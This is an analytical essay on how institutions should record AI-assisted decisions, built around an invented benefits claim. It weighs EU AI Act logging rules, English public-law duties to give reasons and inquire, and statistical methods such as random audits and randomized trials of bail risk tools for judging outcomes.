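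The international draft covers people's actions more fully. *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German technology association VDE, summarizes the draft's three triggers for logging: routine operation, automated monitoring, and human oversight, meaning interventions by users or operators. An official who dismissed a flag might therefore trigger an entry, and the log can include user identifiers where privacy permits. However, the draft does not impose a fixed format and leaves much to the provider.

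The European draft's general definition of *traceability*, which is close to Kroll's, is the ability to trace a system and its history from specification and development to retirement. For Article 12, however, the draft uses a narrower meaning. The logs must let a regulator or the provider reconstruct enough of the system's functioning to check that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

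Claim 417 would pass that test easily. Model 2.3 ran as it should and did the job the office bought it for. The claimant wants to know whether the office should have investigated her and why it stopped her money for 21 days, but the definition covers neither question. It also does not mention claimants, courts or auditors among those who should be able to use the logs.

The draft protects people more through its rule on retention. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must arrange for logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. If an AI system misses a tumour on a scan and doctors find it 14 months later, a log kept for six months would be gone, but one kept under the draft rule would still exist. The rule could also cover welfare decisions, because the draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, including social and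 economic interference. A claimant who loses her home after her benefits are stopped may not get it back, even if the office later repays them.

The provider has to predict how long each kind of harm will take to surface, which is difficult. The benefits model's provider, for example, may know little about evictions. Keeping logs longer also means keeping sensitive personal data longer, mostly about people the system never harmed.

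### What such logs leave out

If police in the EU use a high-risk system to match a face to a database, the log will have to identify the people who verified the match. Article 12 has no equivalent rule for an official who acts on a benefits score, a recruiter who rejects a candidate or a doctor who follows a warning.

Ordinary logging tools may not fill the gap either. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed Langfuse, an open-source tool for logging what language models do. The company's developers could then inspect the model's inputs, outputs and errors, but the tool tracked usage by client organisation and could not identify the person who oversaw a result. To fix this, the company would have had to change its login and logging systems, which might have reduced privacy. The law requires the overseer's name only for biometric identification, but a benefits office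 with a similar log could not show who had dealt with claim 417.

The Act requires human oversight in a different article, Article 14, which obliges providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) stresses that keeping a log is a separate duty. An office could keep faultless logs while its staff approve every recommendation without reading it. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) likewise argues that a log can satisfy the letter of the recording duty and still provide no evidence that effective oversight was possible.

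*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* goes further and argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors do not satisfy even Article 12, at least where people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. Many serious failures in such work come from confusion over roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, and a log of the system alone would not show them. The draft European standard is based on a narrower reading of the article. But the text gives the broader reading some support, because it requires logs to help identify situations in which a system presents a risk, and officials who accept every flag may create such a situation.

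The Act has even fewer requirements for recording outcomes. Deployers must report serious incidents, and providers must monitor their systems after sale, which may lead them to collect some results. But the Act does not generally require anyone to link the log of a case to what later happened to the person. Three weeks without benefits might well not qualify as a serious incident, in which case the log for claim 417 could satisfy the Act without showing that the claimant had done nothing wrong.

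Automatic logs are also less complete and less independent than their supporters suggest. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) concludes that when several AI agents share a task, no single log captures the whole decision, because each agent holds only part of the evidence. The Act gives little guidance on this. Its rules on documentation and record-keeping for high-risk systems never use the word "agent", according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*.

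The log is only partly independent. The official does not write it, but the provider largely decides what goes into it, and either the provider or the deployer keeps it. Both the provider and the deployer may be held accountable for the case.

Some of these gaps are easy to close. *Agentic process evidence* quotes the OWASP AI Security Verification Standard, a set of requirements for secure software, which calls for logs of security-critical actions to include who approved each action, when, and what they decided. An institution could require the same of its own systems whether or not the law does.

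### The log as a base for other records

Supporters of logs can reply that logs deserve priority even if they don't answer every question. If the benefits office has a reliable entry showing what the model computed and what appeared on the screen, it can attach the official's reasons and the outcome to that entry. Without the entry, nobody can tell whether she followed the advice or overrode it, and her reasons may refer to a warning that no longer exists. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) similarly treats the Act's duties on logs, documentation and reporting as preconditions for investigating serious incidents, but adds that the Act has not yet defined a way to prove which version of a model was running.

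The reply is convincing about outcomes. An office can often discover an outcome months later from payment records or a tribunal's ruling, whereas Allegheny County could not have recreated what its faulty screens had displayed. The reply is less convincing about reasons, because what official 22 thought at 09:10 on 3 March is as hard to recover later as what the screen showed her at 09:12. Logs take less work to collect than reasons, but that does not make it safe to leave the reasons until later.

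The reply also depends on being able to link the other records to the log. For that, the log must contain the case identifier, the output displayed and the identity of the person who responded. Article 12 does not expressly require any of these for most high-risk systems. A benefits office that discovered the omission after a complaint might be unable to add the missing information to old entries, so it would have to specify those fields when it bought the system.

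## The view that officials must record their own reasons

Many public lawyers would consider the official's reasons more important than the log. Legislation usually gives the power to stop someone's benefits to a particular person or body, not to a computer. If official 22 uses that power, she must consider the relevant matters and have grounds for her decision, whatever the model computed. Her own recorded reasons are the most direct evidence that she did both.

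In *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, notes that English courts reviewing a public body's decision ask whether the decision-maker considered all the relevant matters and no irrelevant ones, used the power for its proper purpose, and stayed willing to make exceptions. They do not usually ask whether the decision was right. An official may take advice but must not let the adviser dictate the result. Sales thinks an AI-assisted decision could be lawful if the official can show meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the result, and considered all the relevant data.

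Judges in these cases rarely hear witnesses or order a public body to hand over its files. They rely mostly on written evidence and on the body's duty to explain the relevant facts candidly. Official 22 would probably never be questioned in court, so a judge would learn her reasoning mainly from what she wrote.

English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, though a statute or fairness may require them. For example, fairness required a Home Secretary who fixed how long a prisoner must serve to show "how his mind is working". Supporters of this view therefore want institutions to record reasons even when the law does not require them.

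Australian judges have looked more closely at whether a minister personally engaged with the material. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, recounts *Tickner v Chapman*, in which a minister had to consider representations about a sacred site and relied on a summary of them. Justice Kiefel, one of the judges, said a "mere summary" was not enough, because the minister would then be considering "someone else's view" of the representations. Pasquale accepts that a minister need not read every page of a 700-page submission, but expects the minister to consider its core arguments directly. The decision depended on the wording of one heritage statute, but the same worry applies to AI tools that condense a case file, because a caseworker who reads only the summary can't tell what it left out. *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), published by the British digital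 rights group Open Rights Group, examines a tool that the Home Office planned to introduce in January 2026 to summarise asylum cases.

### The Tameside duty to inquire

Officials need information to consider the matters they should, and English law on how hard a public body must look for it comes from a dispute about schools in Tameside. In 1975 the council won government approval to end selection by ability at its five grammar schools. The opposition took control after the May 1976 election and decided to keep the schools selective for the time being, which meant choosing pupils for 240 places before September. The Education Secretary, who could intervene if "satisfied" that the council was acting unreasonably, ordered it to carry out the original plan.

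The House of Lords, in *Secretary of State for Education and Science v. Tameside MBC* (1976), ruled against the minister. Lord Wilberforce accepted that weighing the facts was for the minister alone, but said that if a judgement depends on facts, a court must ask whether those facts exist and whether the minister took them into account. The minister gave no oral evidence, so the judges worked from his department's letters and its officials' sworn statements. They examined the department's points about staff appointments, building contracts and course preparations, and rejected them.

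Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, draws two questions from Lord Diplock's speech in the same case:

1. Did the minister ask himself the right question? He had to decide whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory.
2. Did he take reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it? He knew that teachers had threatened not to cooperate, but had not found out whether the council could manage without them.

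The duty is not very demanding. In a case about the reburial of King Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the public body to decide what to look into. A court will intervene only if no reasonable body could have thought it knew enough.

Huq argues that the duty applies when an official relies on AI. If the advice materially influences a decision, the authority should investigate whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. How much it must investigate depends on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the system. Someone at the benefits office should at least have asked how often a "high risk" flag is right. Official 22 could not have learned this from one file, but the office could have found out once for everyone.

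Legal scholars disagree about how strict the courts should be. Paul Craig, whose textbook Huq discusses, doubts that the existing test is enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is enough, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more a rational decision depends on information about that system's reliability. There is some sign of stricter review where liberty is at stake. Kumar-Banerjee (2026), in *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy*, reads a recent case as imposing a more demanding duty of inquiry on some decisions to detain migrants.

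Huq's argument could apply to the Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides who may not work with children in the UK. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the service's caseworkers now receive an AI-written summary with each referral, about 1,200 a month, and that nobody has published an accuracy figure. The service may have tested the summaries privately. If Huq is right, a person on the barred list could ask a court to consider whether it had, and a caseworker's well-written reasons would not establish that.

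### Article 22C and meaningful human involvement

The UK also has a statutory rule for automated decisions, but it applies only where there is "no meaningful human involvement". The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added the rule as Article 22C of the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law. It covers decisions that use personal data and have a legal or similarly significant effect. The organisation must tell the person affected about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

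These safeguards took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they replaced a general ban on such decisions, which had narrow exceptions, with a more permissive system. In delli Santi's (2025) briefing *The Data Use and Access Bill*, the Open Rights Group asked Parliament to extend the protection to partly automated decisions, but Parliament did not.

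The Act does not fully define "meaningful". Anyone assessing a decision must consider, among other things, how far it rests on profiling, and ministers can make regulations that settle particular kinds of case. Elsewhere, the Act treats a decision by the intelligence services as entirely automated only if nobody had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Under Article 22C, merely having the opportunity to reject a decision is presumably not enough.

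If the invented benefits office were in the UK, official 22's 21 minutes and her specific reason would suggest that she was meaningfully involved. The claimant would then have no rights under Article 22C and would have to rely on general public law, including the Tameside duty. If she had clicked "approve" without opening the file, Article 22C would probably have applied.

This gives institutions a mixed incentive, because a written reason helps to show that a person made the decision and so helps the institution avoid the safeguards. That is fair when the reason is honest, but a token reason may have the same effect. A claimant who suspects that a reason is token has to prove it, usually without access to the office's other files.

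### Reviewability, from commissioning to investigation

*Reviewability* extends the public lawyer's approach from the official's decision to everything that led up to it. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* takes the idea from English administrative law, which treats a decision as a process that begins well before anyone signs it. A process is reviewable if the people responsible keep suitable records at every stage, so that a forum can check it against whatever standard applies. The framework uses the courts' approach but not their standards, so a bank or an employer could use it too.

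| Stage | Steps | Who mainly answers | Example from the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Defining the problem, assessing impact, buying the system | Managers | Why the office wanted to predict overpayments, and its contract with the provider |
| Model building | Collecting and preparing data, training, testing | Developers, with managers' approval | Which past claims the model learned from, and what counted as an overpayment |
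| Decision-making | Putting the system into service, using it, following up | Managers and users | Staff training, the record of claim 417, the letter that stopped the payments |
| Investigation | Auditing, disclosing records | Managers | What an auditor found, and what the office changed as a result |

The early stages matter because an official may rely on an irrelevant fact without knowing it. Suppose a claimant's postcode raised her score because it stood in for her ethnicity. Official 22, who saw only "high risk", might never mention the postcode. A reviewer would find the problem in the choice of inputs and training data, not in the official's reasons.

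A record of her reasons alone could even mislead the reviewer. Cobbe, Lee and Singh warn that incomplete records can make a problem seem to lie where it does not. If the office documents only what its officials thought, every bad decision will look like an official's mistake. Cobbe, Lee and Singh also describe "unwitting opacity", where people fail to record something because they don't realize anyone might need it.

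The framework applies four tests to any information an institution records or discloses. It should be:

- **relevant** to the person or body asking. The claimant in claim 417 wants to know why her payments stopped, and the settings used to train the model won't help her;
- **accurate**, which includes being complete and representative. A file of the office's ten best decisions could be correct in every detail and still fail;
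- **proportionate** to the detail the forum needs. The office need not copy years of her bank statements to explain a £270 mismatch;
- **comprehensible** to that forum. "Settings 14" means something to an engineer and nothing to the claimant.

These tests can conflict, because a record complete enough for an auditor may be too long for a claimant. The institution may therefore need to present one set of records in several ways. Cobbe, Lee and Singh propose a framework but do not test it, and they acknowledge that even a reviewable process may not capture the wider business practices around it.

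### A new administrative record for AI

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes a similar extension for the United States, where courts already review agencies on a formal administrative record. Federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". The article would add three things:

- a *Model and System Dossier* for each AI system used in an administrative action, documenting its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions;
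- a *material-model-change trigger*, which identifies updates that in effect amend the rule the system applies and therefore need formal procedure;
- *deference to audit*, under which courts would check whether an agency had audited its system to set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, instead of deferring to its expertise.

A dossier would be a sensible place to keep the answer to Huq's question about reliability. The office could write the answer once and refer to it in thousands of decisions, which would add little work to each claim. It would have to update the dossier when thresholds change, as well as when models change.

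The article acknowledges the risk of adding more paperwork. It describes a revision of one air pollution limit that took three years, drew 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page introduction. The dossier could become just as burdensome if agencies wrote it mainly to defend themselves in court. It would also be insufficient in individual cases, because a well-audited system can still give bad advice about one claimant, and only the official's reasons show whether she noticed.

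### Sentencing records in US federal courts

US federal courts kept records of this kind long before AI. The judge first calculates a guideline range from the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's criminal history. The range works like a recommendation, the sentence is the decision, and a sentence outside the range is an override. The guidelines bound judges from 1987 until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory. Judges must explain every sentence in open court and give specific written reasons on a standard form when they go outside the range.

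These records let outsiders study judges' decisions in large numbers. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sourcebook of Federal Sentencing Statistics* is in its thirtieth edition. In *The Guidelines Are Not the Sentence*, a law firm's analysis of the commission's data on 805,875 defendants, Rosen reports that judges sentenced within the range 51.5% of the time in fiscal year 2025.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission counts 68.8% of that year's sentences as "under the Guidelines Manual". The two figures differ because the commission classifies sentences outside the range by the judge's stated reasons. If the judge cited a ground that the manual recognises, the sentence counts as under the manual, and if not, it counts as a "variance". Roughly one sentence in six therefore fell outside the range but still counted as following the guidelines. A benefits office that sorted overrides by their stated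 reasons could raise its agreement rate in the same way.

The records show that variances rose from 25% of sentences in 2018 and 2019 to about 33% in 2023, and stood at 31.2% in 2025. They also show wide regional differences, which can be misread. Church, in *U.S. Sentencing Commission Releases 3rd Quarter Data*, reports that about half of the cases in the Southern District of California ended in "fast-track" sentences, a discount for pleading guilty quickly, and only 10.5% in variances. This local programme explains much of the difference, but someone who looked only at how many sentences fell below the range might conclude that judges there often rejected the guidelines.

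The records are weaker evidence of why judges chose a sentence. A judge can choose a sentence first and then find an acceptable reason for it, and the form will look the same as if the reason had come first. The commission's count of below-range variances also includes cases where the judge gave no reason. The form also cannot show whether a shorter sentence was better, because nobody knows at sentencing what the defendant will do after release.

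The categories have also changed. According to the National Law Review, judges used to calculate the range, then consider the "departures" listed in the manual, and then weigh the broader factors in the sentencing statute. The commission removed the second step on 1 November 2025. *U.S. Sentencing Commission revises Statement of Reasons form* (2025) reports that a new form took effect the same day. A sentence once recorded as a departure under the manual may now be recorded as a variance, so a jump in variances after that date would not necessarily mean that judges had changed their behaviour.

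Sentencing is in one respect an easier case than AI advice, because the defence can check the arithmetic behind a guideline range and argue about it before the judge. The claimant in claim 417 never saw the score, so she could not check or dispute it.

### Late, copied and AI-drafted reasons

Sceptics object that written reasons may have little to do with how an official decided. The official can write them after a complaint, paste them from a template or let the AI draft them.

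Sales notes that under English law, a public body that had to give reasons at the time of a decision cannot ordinarily change or expand them later, particularly without support from a record made at the time. But where the body gave no reasons, judges have sometimes accepted a later explanation. This is awkward, because an office that wrote one thin sentence may have less room to explain its decision than one that wrote nothing. Sales suggests that courts might allow later reasons more readily for automated systems, since reasons may be hard to produce at the time, while still examining them with care.

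Institutions can guard against reasons being written or altered after the decision. If official 22 had to type hers before the decision took effect, and the office sent the latest hash to an outside auditor that evening, nobody could later improve it without detection. She may still have seen "high risk" at 09:12 and spent the next 19 minutes looking for something to justify it. The provisional view she entered at 09:10 helps a reader judge whether she did.

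Template wording is harder to judge, because public administration should be consistent and two claims with the same mismatch in pay may deserve the same decision and the same sentence. A practical test is whether the reason would still be true if it were pasted into another file. "I have considered all the evidence and agree with the assessment" fails this test because it would fit every claim in the office. A specific reason, such as "Employer reports £270 a month more than she declared", fits very few claims, and the claimant can challenge it by showing that the employer confused her with someone else.

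AI-drafted reasons pass that test easily, because a language model can fill a paragraph with details from the file. Pasquale describes a plan by Nevada's unemployment agency to have an AI system read hearing transcripts and evidence, recommend a ruling and supply the analysis for it. The agency hoped to cut the time for each ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each recommendation and sign it if they agreed. If they disagreed, they would revise the document, and the agency would investigate the discrepancy.

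That arrangement makes agreeing much easier than disagreeing, because a referee who agrees only has to sign a finished document, while one who disagrees has to write and sets off an investigation. Experts warned that a Nevada court cannot replace the referee's judgement with its own, so mistakes could also be hard to correct. Pasquale's deeper objection is that reasons should come from a person who has engaged with the arguments, which a signature under generated text doesn't show.

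One response is to record the AI's reasoning more faithfully. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) proposes software that logs each step of an AI system's reasoning as it happens and holds some cases until a person has reviewed them. In a test on 11 appeals against refusals of medical treatment, two comparison systems each let five or six wrong answers through without alerting a reviewer, while Seck's let through none, but 11 cases are too few to establish much. Even if the software worked perfectly, it would not record the official's reasons.

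A better safeguard is to ask the official for a short reason before showing any draft, and then keep each version of the text, as CHAP does for agents' proposals. The office should ask for reasons when officials agree as well as when they override, because otherwise they can easily avoid writing by agreeing.

The benefits office could ask for reasons only on the 200 flagged claims and the 30 others that its official chose to investigate, rather than on all 1,000. That would cover every override and every investigation, and at three minutes per reason it would take 11.5 hours instead of 50. The other 770 claims would have no individual reasons, which is a real loss if the model misses a whole type of overpayment, but random checks on a few of them would probably be more useful than recording 770 times that nothing looked wrong.

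## The view that decisions should be judged by measured outcomes

Official 22 gave a specific and accurate reason for investigating claim 417, but the claim turned out to be correct. Whether a £270 mismatch in pay justifies an investigation depends on how often such mismatches lead to an overpayment. Supporters of this view therefore treat the record mainly as data. They would link recommendations, decisions and outcomes across thousands of cases, and judge the system and its users by the results.

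Supporters of this view have a good argument against relying on reasons alone. An official could consider every relevant matter, write it all down, and still choose claims less well than a simple formula would, while another could write poor reasons and choose well. Nobody could tell from their files which of them chose better.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores in criminal courts. It covers three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a person, and whether people decide better when they have it. Answering one does not settle the others. For example, a tool might predict better than judges without improving their decisions, because they ignore it. A provider's accuracy figures usually cover only the first question, and even those figures may be modest. In one review the paper cites, six pretrial tools scored between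 0.64 and 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

The main obstacle to judging decisions by results is that the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe, a problem called *selective labels*. The invented benefits office found 60 overpayments among the 150 flagged claims its official investigated, but has no outcomes for the 50 she dismissed.

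If *x* of those 50 contained an overpayment, the system's true hit rate on its 200 flags is (60 + *x*) / 200. Since *x* could be anything from 0 to 50, the true hit rate could be anywhere from 30% to 55%.

The office can't apply the 40% hit rate from the 150 investigated claims to the 50 dismissed ones. That would assume the dismissed claims were just as likely to contain an overpayment, and so that the official's choice of which flags to dismiss was no better than chance. The office is trying to find out whether that is true.

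The same gap makes it hard to judge the official. Of the 30 unflagged claims she investigated, 6 (20%) contained an overpayment. If she had instead investigated 30 of the 50 flagged claims she dismissed, picked at random, she would have found 30 × *x*/50, or 0.6*x*, overpayments on average. Her overrides therefore raised the yield of her 180 investigations only if fewer than 10 of the 50 dismissed claims contained an overpayment.

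This calculation keeps the number of investigations the same. Comparing raw hit rates instead can give the wrong answer. If *x* were 12, the system's full list of 200 would have a hit rate of 36%, while the official found overpayments in 66 of her 180 claims, or 36.7%, so she would appear to have done better than the system. But 180 investigations of flagged claims alone would have found about 67 overpayments, one more than she did. If the office had taken the highest-scoring of the 50 first, it might have found more.

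Statistical adjustment can sometimes fill the gap, but it requires assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges for some measures of performance when decision-makers know things that the data leave out, and obtains single figures only under two further conditions. In the benefits office, the first condition is that investigated and dismissed claims with the same recorded facts do not differ in any other way that matters. The second is that every kind of claim has some chance of investigation. The first condition fails if the official dismissed a claim because of a letter on file that never reached the database. It becomes more plausible as the record includes more of what she saw.

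### What a random audit can settle

The most direct remedy is to investigate some of the dismissed claims. Suppose the office picks 20 of the 50 at random and finds 2 overpayments. That 10% rate suggests about 5 overpayments among all 50, which is below the break-even figure of 10.

However, the sample is too small to show whether the official's overrides helped or hurt. If exactly 10 of the 50 contained an overpayment, a random sample of 20 would include two or fewer of those 10 about 14% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, the audit is consistent with anywhere from 2 to 13 overpayments among the 50.

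The office learns more about the system from the audit. With a total between 2 and 13, the hit rate on the 200 flags is between 31% and 36.5%, a narrower range than 30% to 55%. Investigating the remaining 30 claims would give the exact figure for this batch.

Managers probably also want to know whether the official's judgement will help with next month's claims. The 20% hit rate on the claims she added is an unreliable predictor too, because it is based on only 30 claims. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 39%. The office would need about 200 claims of each kind to have an 80% chance of telling a 10% rate from a 20% rate. She adds only 30 claims per 1,000, so the office would have to process nearly 7,000 claims to collect 200 that she added.

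Audits also harm people whose claims are correct. In this example, 18 such people would face an investigation that a trained official thought unnecessary. The office could reduce the harm by continuing to pay them while it checks. It would still need the random checks suggested earlier on the 770 claims that neither the system nor the official picked.

### Comparing officials who receive similar cases

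An office with many officials can learn about dismissed claims without extra investigations if it assigns claims to officials at random. Some officials will dismiss more flags than others, and that variation works somewhat like an experiment.

Suppose a second official receives another 1,000 claims, also with 200 flagged. She investigates only 100 of them and finds 48 overpayments, whereas the first official investigated 150 and found 60. As the share investigated rises from 50% to 75%, the hit rate falls from 48% to 40%. If the trend is linear, an official who investigated every flagged claim would have a hit rate of 32%, or 64 overpayments. Only 4 of the first official's 50 dismissed claims would then have contained an overpayment, so that official did well to dismiss them.

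The answer depends on the assumption of a straight line. The first official's extra 50 investigations found 12 more overpayments. If overpayments were just as common in the last 50 claims, those claims would also contain 12, and she should have investigated them. A real study needs many officials, preferably including some who investigate almost every flag, so that the line does not have to extend far beyond the data.

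Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used this approach to study bail decisions. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better in both accuracy and fairness.

In a 2023 working paper of the same title, Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm scored each defendant separately on the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention if the new-arrest score was 6, the maximum. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. By law, judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, so the researchers had a clear standard for comparing them.

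The method has four steps:

1. Find the share of defendants that a judge releases, say 80%.
2. Identify the defendants the algorithm would release if it had to release the same share, which means the 80% with the lowest scores.
3. Estimate how many of those people would miss court or be arrested. The judge detained some of them, so their outcomes are missing. But the judges worked in rotating shifts, and which judge a defendant got was close to random among people arrested at the same time and place. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate among low-scoring defendants against the misconduct rate of those released, drew a line through the points, and read off the misconduct rate at 100% released.
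4. Subtract that estimate from the misconduct rate among the people the judge actually released.

Using the same release rate separates skill from leniency. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, but prefers to release more of them, gets a difference of zero. A positive difference means she ranks them less accurately.

The estimate depends mostly on the third step. When the researchers assumed nothing about the detained defendants, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. Using the line, they estimated the share at 90%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

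On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rate. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released defendants at random, though that figure is less certain. Of the people judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested. The researchers estimated that the rate would have been 14.7% if everybody had been released, which would mean that the detained defendants were on average less risky than the released ones.

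The judges' rates of agreement with the algorithm would not have shown any of this. The researchers found no significant link between how often judges overrode the algorithm and how well they performed, and the better and worse judges overrode it for defendants with similar recorded characteristics.

The better and worse judges seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and ability to pay, while the worse ones attached more to demographic factors such as race. Unrelated events also swayed the worse judges. After they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for other defendants fell by as much as 12 percentage points, according to a chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*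 (2024). The better judges' release rate showed no such drop.

The results are much stronger evidence about the group than about any one judge. Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second, so the differences were not just luck. But Angelova and colleagues considered most of the estimates for individual judges too imprecise to be reliable. A court could therefore use such a study to redesign training or limit overrides, but could not fairly use it to discipline a named judge.

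The study has two main weak points. The first is the line, but the researchers got similar results when they drew it in other ways. When they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for judges beyond that, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The second is the assumption that judges were trying only to prevent misconduct. Counting only missed court dates, only new arrests or the estimated social cost of each offence made little difference, although judges may have had aims that none of these measures captures.

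The result may also depend on how little information these judges gathered themselves. They usually decided from a written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. An official with a full file and time to telephone an employer is more likely to find information that the system lacks.

### Showing the recommendation at random

An institution can also run an experiment in which the software computes a recommendation for every case but displays it in only a randomly chosen half. A person makes every decision, so the experiment is possible even where the law forbids automated decisions.

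Suppose the benefits office tries this with 2,000 claims and gets these results:

| | Recommendation shown | Recommendation hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Investigations | 180 | 180 |
| Overpayments found | 66 | 54 |
| Correct claims investigated | 114 | 126 |
| Overpayments missed | *N* − 66 | *N* − 54 |

*N* is the total number of overpayments among the 1,000 claims in each half. Nobody knows what it is. But because chance alone decided which claims went into which half, *N* should be about the same in both. The difference in missed overpayments is therefore:

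(*N* − 66) − (*N* − 54) = −12

The difference in missed overpayments does not depend on the unknown *N*. If there were 100 overpayments in each half, officials missed 34 with the recommendation and 46 without it. If there were 400, they missed 334 and 346. Either way, they missed 12 fewer when they could see the recommendation. They also investigated 12 fewer correct claims.

The experiment shows only how much the recommendation changed the decisions, not how good they are overall, since missing 34 overpayments out of 100 is very different from missing 334 out of 400. A gap of 12 could also easily arise by chance with this many claims, so a real trial would need to be several times larger.

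Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, prove the general result for bail. The missing outcomes are the other way round there, because a court learns what a defendant does after release without cash bail, but not what a defendant given cash bail would have done without it. Let *g* be the unknown share of defendants who would commit no new crime if released without cash bail. They fall into two groups:

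*g* = *R* + *B*

*R* is the share whom the judge released without cash bail and who committed no crime, which the court can observe. *B* is the share on whom the judge imposed cash bail needlessly, which it can't. Write 1 for the cases where the judge saw the tool and 0 for the cases where the judge did not. Random assignment makes *g* the same in both groups, apart from chance, so:

*R*₁ + *B*₁ = *R*₀ + *B*₀, and therefore *B*₁ − *B*₀ = *R*₀ − *R*₁

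The change in needless bail, which nobody can observe, equals a difference that anyone with the records can calculate. The other kind of mistake is a release followed by a new crime. Its share, *C*, is observable in both groups. The overall effect of the tool on errors is:

(*C*₁ − *C*₀) + *w* × (*R*₀ − *R*₁)

Here *w* is how bad a needless cash bail is compared with a release that leads to a crime. Somebody has to choose *w*, just as somebody has to choose a risk threshold.

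The proof assumes that the tool affects the defendant only through the judge's decision. This assumption fails if the judge tells a defendant that the tool predicts reoffending and the defendant behaves differently as a result. The proof also assumes that seeing the tool's recommendation in one case does not change how the judge decides the next. This is harder to guarantee, because a judge who sees recommendations all morning may learn to anticipate them in the afternoon. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this second assumption more credible.

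Another response is to randomise people instead of cases. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes trials that randomise individual decisions, decision-makers, or whole clusters of decision-makers. If some officials always see the recommendations and others never do, no official can carry lessons from cases with recommendations to cases without them. But an office with ten officials then has only ten units to compare, however many claims they handle.

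### The Dane County trial

The court in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran such an experiment with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used risk tool. It turns nine facts about a person's age and criminal history into scores for the risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the person go without paying a deposit.

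Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests, from about 40% of the cases in the trial. An earlier, 2024 version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives the counts:

| PSA recommendation | Judge's decision | PSA hidden | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
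| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| **Total** | | **943** | **948** |

The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge could not see it and in 24.5% when the judge could. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0.

The judge's decisions matched about 70% of the recommendations even when the judge hadn't seen them, so seeing the tool doesn't explain most of the agreement. The same may be true of the benefits office's 92% agreement rate. The office can't tell how much of that agreement the tool caused unless it hides some recommendations for a period.

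The extra agreement did not make the decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the overall error rate, in needless cash bail or in releases followed by a new crime. The judge imposed cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the tool and 25.6% with it.

The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, so we can only estimate a range for the PSA's performance. Where the judge chose a signature bond, the outcome is known. Where the tool recommended cash bail and the judge imposed it, both were right or both were wrong. The uncertainty comes from cases where the tool recommended a signature bond and the judge imposed cash bail. There were fairly few of these, 89 with the tool hidden and 70 with it shown.

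Within that range, the PSA alone would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge did. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts, would have done so too, though much stronger models have since replaced it. Which is better overall depends on *w*. The judge working alone clearly did better than the PSA if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a crime. For lower values, the data did not show which was better.

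*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports on the full trial, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and followed people for two years. The tool changed some decisions. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% were released on a signature bond with the tool and 58% without it. But 28% of people in the group with the tool committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly either.

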